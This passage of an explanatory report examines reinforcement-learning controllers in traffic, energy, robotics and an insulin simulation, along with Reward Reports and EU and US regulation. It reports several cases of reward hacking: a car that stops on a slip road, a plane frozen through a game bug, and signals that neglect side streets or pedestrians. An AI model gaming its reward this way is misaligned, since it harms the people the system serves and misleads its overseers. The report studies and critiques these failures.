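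The evidence is best for cooling, where Luo and colleagues alternated their controller with well-tuned rules, but the developers measured the savings themselves. The speed-limit signs have run for much longer, but they used two algorithms during the year in which researchers counted crashes.

### Most used, most harmful and least measured

Walking robots probably account for the most learned controllers in everyday use. Boston Dynamics put one in the standard software of a commercial product, whereas most of the other cases are single sites or experiments. This judgement is based on public announcements, and it could be wrong if companies are training cooling or drone software privately. Roads would rank first by the number of people exposed each day, because one set of signs or signals controls everyone who drives past.

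A single failure could do the most harm on an electricity network, where it could cut off hospitals, water pumps and traffic signals at once. Learned controllers have very little direct authority over these networks today, but the danger would grow quickly if operators let one act on its own, or if a company installed the same policy in several hundred thousand home batteries. Among the systems that already move hardware without human approval, a humanoid robot working beside people is the most immediate concern, though a fall would hurt far fewer people than a blackout could.

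Harm could go unmeasured longest at traffic signals. Wear in a chemical plant eventually shows up in maintenance bills, and crashes show up in police records, but nobody records the extra minute a pedestrian waits every morning. None of the four AI signal projects described earlier published pedestrian delays in its main results. A city could run such a system for years and report shorter vehicle queues without ever finding out whether it had made pedestrians wait longer.

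### The insulin simulation

Pan and colleagues included an insulin pump in their study of flawed rewards. Their simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, models a patient with type 1 diabetes who eats meals and wears a slightly inaccurate glucose sensor. Every five minutes, the policy receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and decides how much insulin to give.

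The proxy was a medical risk score for the chance of a dangerous fall in blood sugar. The true objective was the expected cost of treatment, including emergency hospital visits and insulin. Larger policies reduced the health risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive overall at $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. Of the five rewards in the study that led to worse results on the true objective, this was the only one without a sudden change in behaviour.

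At these prices, one emergency visit costs the same as 4,219 units of insulin. If a larger policy gives 10 extra units a day, the patient pays $1,168 more a year. The policy must prevent one visit every 14 months to cover that cost.

Pan and colleagues classify this as misalignment because a patient with little money may prefer the cheapest treatment to the safest. Many doctors would say that the larger policy worked as it should. The cost formula also counts only the hospital bill for a severe episode, not the fear, the injuries or the risk of death. If avoiding an episode is worth $10,000 to the patient, the extra insulin is worth buying even if it prevents only one episode every eight and a half years.

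One way to tell a badly written reward from a disagreement about goals is to show the resulting behaviour to the people who wrote the reward. Designers who wanted short journeys would correct the formula if they saw a car stopped on a slip road. A doctor who asked for low health risk and got it would leave the formula alone, but a patient who pays for the insulin might object. By this test, the insulin case is mainly a dispute over whose objective should count.

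A reward that ignores price could be wrong even if the doctor cares only about health. The simulated patient receives every dose the policy chooses, but a real patient who can't afford the insulin may ration it, which raises the health risk.

The epidemic simulation in the same study has a similar problem. Its proxy covered public health and the economy but left out political consequences. The larger policy network imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals filled up, and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as misaligned because restrictions without visible illness may cause unrest. Policymakers could reasonably disagree about whether the objective should include that risk.

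No approved insulin device is known to use RL. The main automated pumps use feedback control or model predictive control, and some adapt their settings to the user. In a 2023 paper in Nature Medicine, Guangyu Wang and colleagues tested an RL system that recommended insulin doses for 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, a very different setting from a pump running unsupervised at home.

### Do slow physics and imperfect simulators protect people?

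AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* that learned control is less dangerous in the physical world than online. Policies often learn tricks that depend on errors in their simulator, and those tricks stop working on real equipment. Physical objects also respond far more slowly than computers, so a policy has fewer chances to find and repeat a trick. In a digital service, the training environment can be identical to the real one and feedback is almost instant, so Lambert expects more exploitation in software that recommends videos or manages email and bank accounts.

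The robotics cases support him on simulator errors. Simulated creatures that used a collision error to launch themselves could not do so with real bodies. In Pan and colleagues' video game, some policies used a bug to freeze the plane at the start of the level, which would be impossible with a real aircraft. The game clock kept running, so the plane "survived" without flying anywhere.

But many of the worst tricks in these cases don't depend on simulator errors. The policies exploit a gap in the reward, and that gap remains when they control real hardware. A real car can also stop on a slip road, and a real heating system can also stay off. The chiller controller that worked around a badly calibrated thermometer learned to do so on a real plant.

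An imperfect simulator also causes failures. Random errors in vehicle counts made one learned signal controller six times as slow as a timetable, although its reward had not changed. The mismatch between simulator and reality can stop an exploit from working on real hardware, but it can also make an otherwise sound policy dangerous, so it is a poor safeguard. Developers are also working hard to remove it. Researchers who tuned their simulator to match a real Spot robot made the robot much faster, but the closer match would also have made any exploit learned in simulation more likely to work on the real robot.

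Lambert's point about speed holds best for controllers that keep learning after installation. The Brussels heating policy got 34 years of practice in 11 minutes in a simulator. The controller in the Indiana house updated once a day, so it would need decades to try as many things. A frozen policy's training ends before it is installed, so slow physics no longer limits what training can find.

Some physical processes are also fast. Plasma can escape confinement in a few milliseconds, and a relay disconnects a faulty power line in a fraction of a second. Internet-connected devices combine slow physical processes with fast digital signals. A car charger takes hours to fill a battery, but a price signal can start 200 chargers at once.

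These cases can't show whether digital systems carry more risk overall, since nearly all of them involve hardware. They do suggest a narrower version of Lambert's claim, that physical equipment protects people from tricks that wouldn't work under real physics, and gives them time to react when the system is slow and someone measures the harm. It offers little protection when the reward leaves out something important.

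### A typology of design choices

Lambert also helped write *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper that treats transport and energy as sectors at risk. In it, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues argue that regulators of RL need to look at how designers set up the task, because checking the finished system's outputs comes too late. They connect four design choices with four risks.

| Design choice | Risk in the white paper | Closest match among these cases |
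|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the policy looks | Information flows to the wrong parties | A signal that never lets out a side-street car |
| What the reward measures | Reward hacking | A car that stops on a slip road |
| What information the policy receives | Regulatory capture | A signal with no input for pedestrians |
| How many policies learn or act together | Goodhart's law: a measure stops working once others respond to it | Car chargers that all start at midnight |

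The design choices fit the cases better than the risks do. The paper illustrates the planning horizon with a self-driving car. A short horizon leaves out costs that arrive later, so the car may brake hard just before each stop sign. With a very long horizon, it may drive very slowly to save fuel or prepare for a busy junction miles ahead. Neither of these problems, nor the neglected side street, has much to do with information reaching the wrong people.

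For transport, Gilbert and colleagues consider regulatory capture the main danger. They describe a company with a fleet of automated cars across a whole city. If the cars don't respond to pedestrians' eye contact or drivers' hand signals, other road users must adapt to them, and the city may rebuild its junctions to suit the company's sensors. The company would in effect decide who may use the road and how. None of the road cases has gone that far. On Interstate 24, the researchers instead restricted the policy because the traffic centre required speed limits that staff could explain. But that was a public project on one road, and a company running a private fleet would have less reason to accept such restrictions.

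In energy, Gilbert and colleagues warn that RL can cut costs more easily than it can make supply resilient, so customers would notice the savings before the lost resilience. The competition results and the example of the two power lines fit this well. They illustrate the danger with the 2016 blackout in South Australia, where an automatic attempt to bring in power from Victoria overloaded the connection between the states. That event involved no learned controller, so it is evidence about power networks and applies to RL only by analogy.

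*Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) describes an effect that none of the four choices fully captures. It calls this exogenous feedback, because it comes from outside the task the designers defined. For example, a smart thermostat responds to temperature and learns from past temperatures, but the people in the house also change their clothes and habits in response to it, which changes the conditions the thermostat later responds to. A simulator of the house would not show this. Similar changes could follow at the Japanese chemical plant if staff forget how to run the valves by hand, or on Interstate 24 if drivers stop believing the signs.

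### What a Reward Report would record

The white paper's main proposal is the Reward Report, a public document that states what a system optimises and why. Developers would write it before installation and update it as the system or its surroundings change. The fields in the table come from the proposal, but the entries are invented for the merge experiment.

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Short journeys for all drivers |
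| Performance metric | Average speed |
| Oversight metric | Longest wait on the slip road |
| Stakeholders | Motorway drivers, joining drivers, the road agency |
| Known failure modes | Automated car stops and doesn't merge |
| Update trigger | Any wait over 60 seconds, or a larger network |

The oversight metric is the most useful line because it can reveal failures nobody predicted. A designer who tested only a small network might have left "known failure modes" blank, but a record of the longest wait would still have revealed the stopped car. The same idea would help at traffic signals, where a city could report pedestrian waits without including them in the reward.

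Under the proposal, designers would also record the rewards they rejected. A reader of a system's Reward Report could then see, for instance, that its designers had considered journey time and dropped it because average speed was easier to measure. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, add that developers should state what evidence would prove their assumptions wrong. Nearly all the driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail left out information more basic than this.

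A report can't make anyone measure a harm they would rather not know about, and it could also discourage honesty. Gilbert and colleagues want people who are harmed to be able to use the reports in court, where liability often depends on whether the designer could have foreseen the harm. A company's lawyers might therefore prefer a short list of known failure modes. Regulators could reduce that temptation by choosing the oversight metrics themselves.

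### European rules and their dates

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. These duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

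| Equipment | How the AI rules reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic and utility systems | Directly, through the AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices such as insulin pumps | AI Act together with medical-device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Industrial robots and other machinery | New requirements in machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and civil aircraft, including drones | Later changes to vehicle and aviation law | No single date |

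The duties apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private electricity company that installs a controller in 2027 could therefore keep it for years without meeting the new duties. Writing a new reward function would presumably count as a significant design change, but it is less clear whether routine retraining would.

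It is harder to tell which learned controllers are safety components. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. The developer decides the intended purpose. According to the regulation's introduction, a system meant solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or convenience has no safety function.

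A European version of the Interstate 24 signs would probably qualify as high-risk, since their purpose is to warn drivers of queues. A signal controller sold to shorten queues has no safety function, so it would qualify only if its failure endangered people, and its supplier could point out that the conflict monitor prevents the most dangerous failures. Software that saves energy in a data centre is even less likely to qualify, but the European Commission gives a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as an example of a high-risk system.

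This definition fits reward hacking badly. A policy that holds a side street at red to shorten the main queue is doing what it was rewarded for in training, so it has not failed or malfunctioned in the usual sense. If people start crossing against the light, a court might still find that the controller endangers them, but a supplier could argue the opposite in good faith. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) have separate sections on road traffic and electricity, but the document is a consultation draft.

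For systems that do qualify, the Act comes closer than most laws to requiring scrutiny of the objective. The developer must assess the risks and state in the technical documentation what the system is designed to optimise for, which is the core of a Reward Report. But the Act doesn't specify how a city should weigh pedestrians' time against drivers' time.

### American rules and autonomous weapons

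The United States has no equivalent law covering all these sectors, so each regulator applies its own rules.

Car manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, most of which concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve driving software before sale, but it can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. A crash can lead to a recall, but a driving policy that makes journeys longer for drivers on a slip road probably would not. For signals and variable speed limits, a national manual regulates what drivers and pedestrians see, including crossing times and the length of yellow lights. Local agencies largely decide whether to favour a main road or a side street.

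The Federal Aviation Administration's ordinary rules for small drones limit how high and where they fly. Without an airworthiness certificate, even a drone in the heavier categories allowed to fly over people must not cause a worse injury than a rigid object transferring 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules) of energy. The Delft racing drone carried 385 joules at top speed. The injury depends on how much of that energy reaches a person, but the comparison shows why a limit on impact is useful, since it protects people below whether or not the controller's reward accounts for them.

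Mandatory reliability standards require planners and operators of the high-voltage electricity network to prepare for the loss of a single element. A controller that saved money by using up the reserve kept for such a loss would make its operator violate the standards, however the developers had trained it. The standards generally cover only the high-voltage network, so they would not protect a neighbourhood transformer from being overloaded by 200 identical car chargers.

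The FDA reviews evidence that an automated insulin controller is safe and effective for patients, and it can approve a plan for future software changes in advance. It doesn't consider price. In the insulin simulation, larger policies improved patients' health but raised the cost of treatment, so an FDA review would assess only the health outcome.

Military systems fall outside most of these rules, and the AI Act excludes AI used only for military purposes. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The laws of war still apply to whoever uses such a weapon.

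### Which rules test the objective?

| Rules | What they test | Objective or hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, once it applies | Risk management, documents, human oversight | Objective, but mainly on paper |
| US vehicle standards | Mostly equipment and crash protection | Hardware |
| US traffic-control manual | What signs and signals display | Hardware and displays |
| US small-drone rules | Flight limits, injury on impact | Hardware and operating limits |
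| US grid reliability standards | Whether the network survives a failure | One part of the true objective |
| US medical-device review | Patients' health | The true objective for health, without cost |

The grid standards and the medical review measure a result that people want, so officials can detect a bad reward without reading it, as long as the damage shows up in that result. This approach may be more practical in other sectors than asking traffic engineers to inspect neural networks. A city could approve a signal controller only if the longest pedestrian wait and the delay on side streets stay within set limits, and use the same limits for a learned policy and a timetable.

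Someone still has to choose which results count in such a test. Drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians would set different limits for the same junction, as a doctor and a patient might for the same pump. Gilbert and colleagues argue that this choice should be debated publicly, because otherwise the engineer who writes the reward makes it for everyone else.
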